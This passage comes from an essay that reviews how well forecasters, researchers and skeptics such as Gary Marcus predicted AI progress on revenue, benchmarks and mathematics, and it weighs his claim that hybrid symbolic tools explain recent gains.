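| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

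These forecasters were fairly accurate about benchmarks but predicted only about half the actual revenue. Part of that error came from a starting figure that was several months old, though Epoch AI estimates that with an updated one they would still have forecast at most about $19 billion. They also overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

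The forecasters were too optimistic on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because it put the error rate at 5–10%. But OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the problems. A model without inside knowledge might therefore have been unable to score much above 84%, so the median forecast of 88% may have been too high because of faults in the test rather than the models' limitations.

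In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from several groups and found that most had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

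The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Marcus was therefore not unusual in dismissing the idea, but by calling it "pure fantasy" he left less room for error than Todd did.

Taylor's review of public predictions about 2025 seems to reach the opposite conclusion, because it found that most of them had overestimated progress. Taylor marked down Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably surpass any single human, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. But Taylor notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect the most progress. Todd mostly compared numerical forecasts from whole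 groups, which gives a better idea of what informed people expected.

Neither review supports everything the optimists said. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026. A skeptic who predicted slow economic change and rapid benchmark progress would have done very well.

### Symbolic tools and moved goalposts

Marcus has long argued that neural networks need help from symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules, logic and ordinary programs. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he says AI companies have quietly adopted such methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, while publicly maintaining that scaling is enough. This defense, if accepted, would turn some of his apparent failures into successes.

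He was already making this argument in 2022, when his seventh prediction called for explicit tools for reasoning and planning. Some important advances fit it. OpenAI's guaranteed output format depends on conventional code that blocks any token that would break the rules. The programs that language models write to solve ARC-AGI puzzles are also symbolic, as are the software tests a coding agent uses to check whether its change works.

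A participant in the discussion of the dataset replied that such agents are exactly the hybrid systems Marcus says he wants, but that he doesn't give them credit. The language model still does the creative and flexible part of the work, choosing what to try and writing the program, while the surrounding software runs the program and returns the result. Similar tools without a language model had existed for decades and had done nothing comparable.

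The defense also doesn't cover some of the biggest gains. The models that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched a symbolic planning program by writing out its reasoning. Marcus was right that hybrids would become important, but wrong if he meant that neural networks could not reason well without symbolic parts. Testing a current agent with and without its tools would show how much each part contributes to a particular task.

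Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts. Marcus's critics say that whenever AI succeeds at a task he said it failed, he replaces it with a harder one. The progression of his tasks from frogs on a log to Nobel-caliber discoveries supports them, although the harder tasks are part of a bet about AGI and were never meant to test GPT-2. Marcus makes the same complaint about optimists' deadlines. In April 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted superhuman performance at anything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no reply.

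Replacing a test that has become too easy is reasonable, as long as the person who set it says what passing it showed. Alexander's bet met this standard because its terms fixed the prompts, the deadline and the number of attempts in advance. Marcus and Brundage agreed beforehand that success at eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality in AI. They also disclosed the change to the proof task, but have left their judges to decide what makes a novel Pulitzer-caliber.
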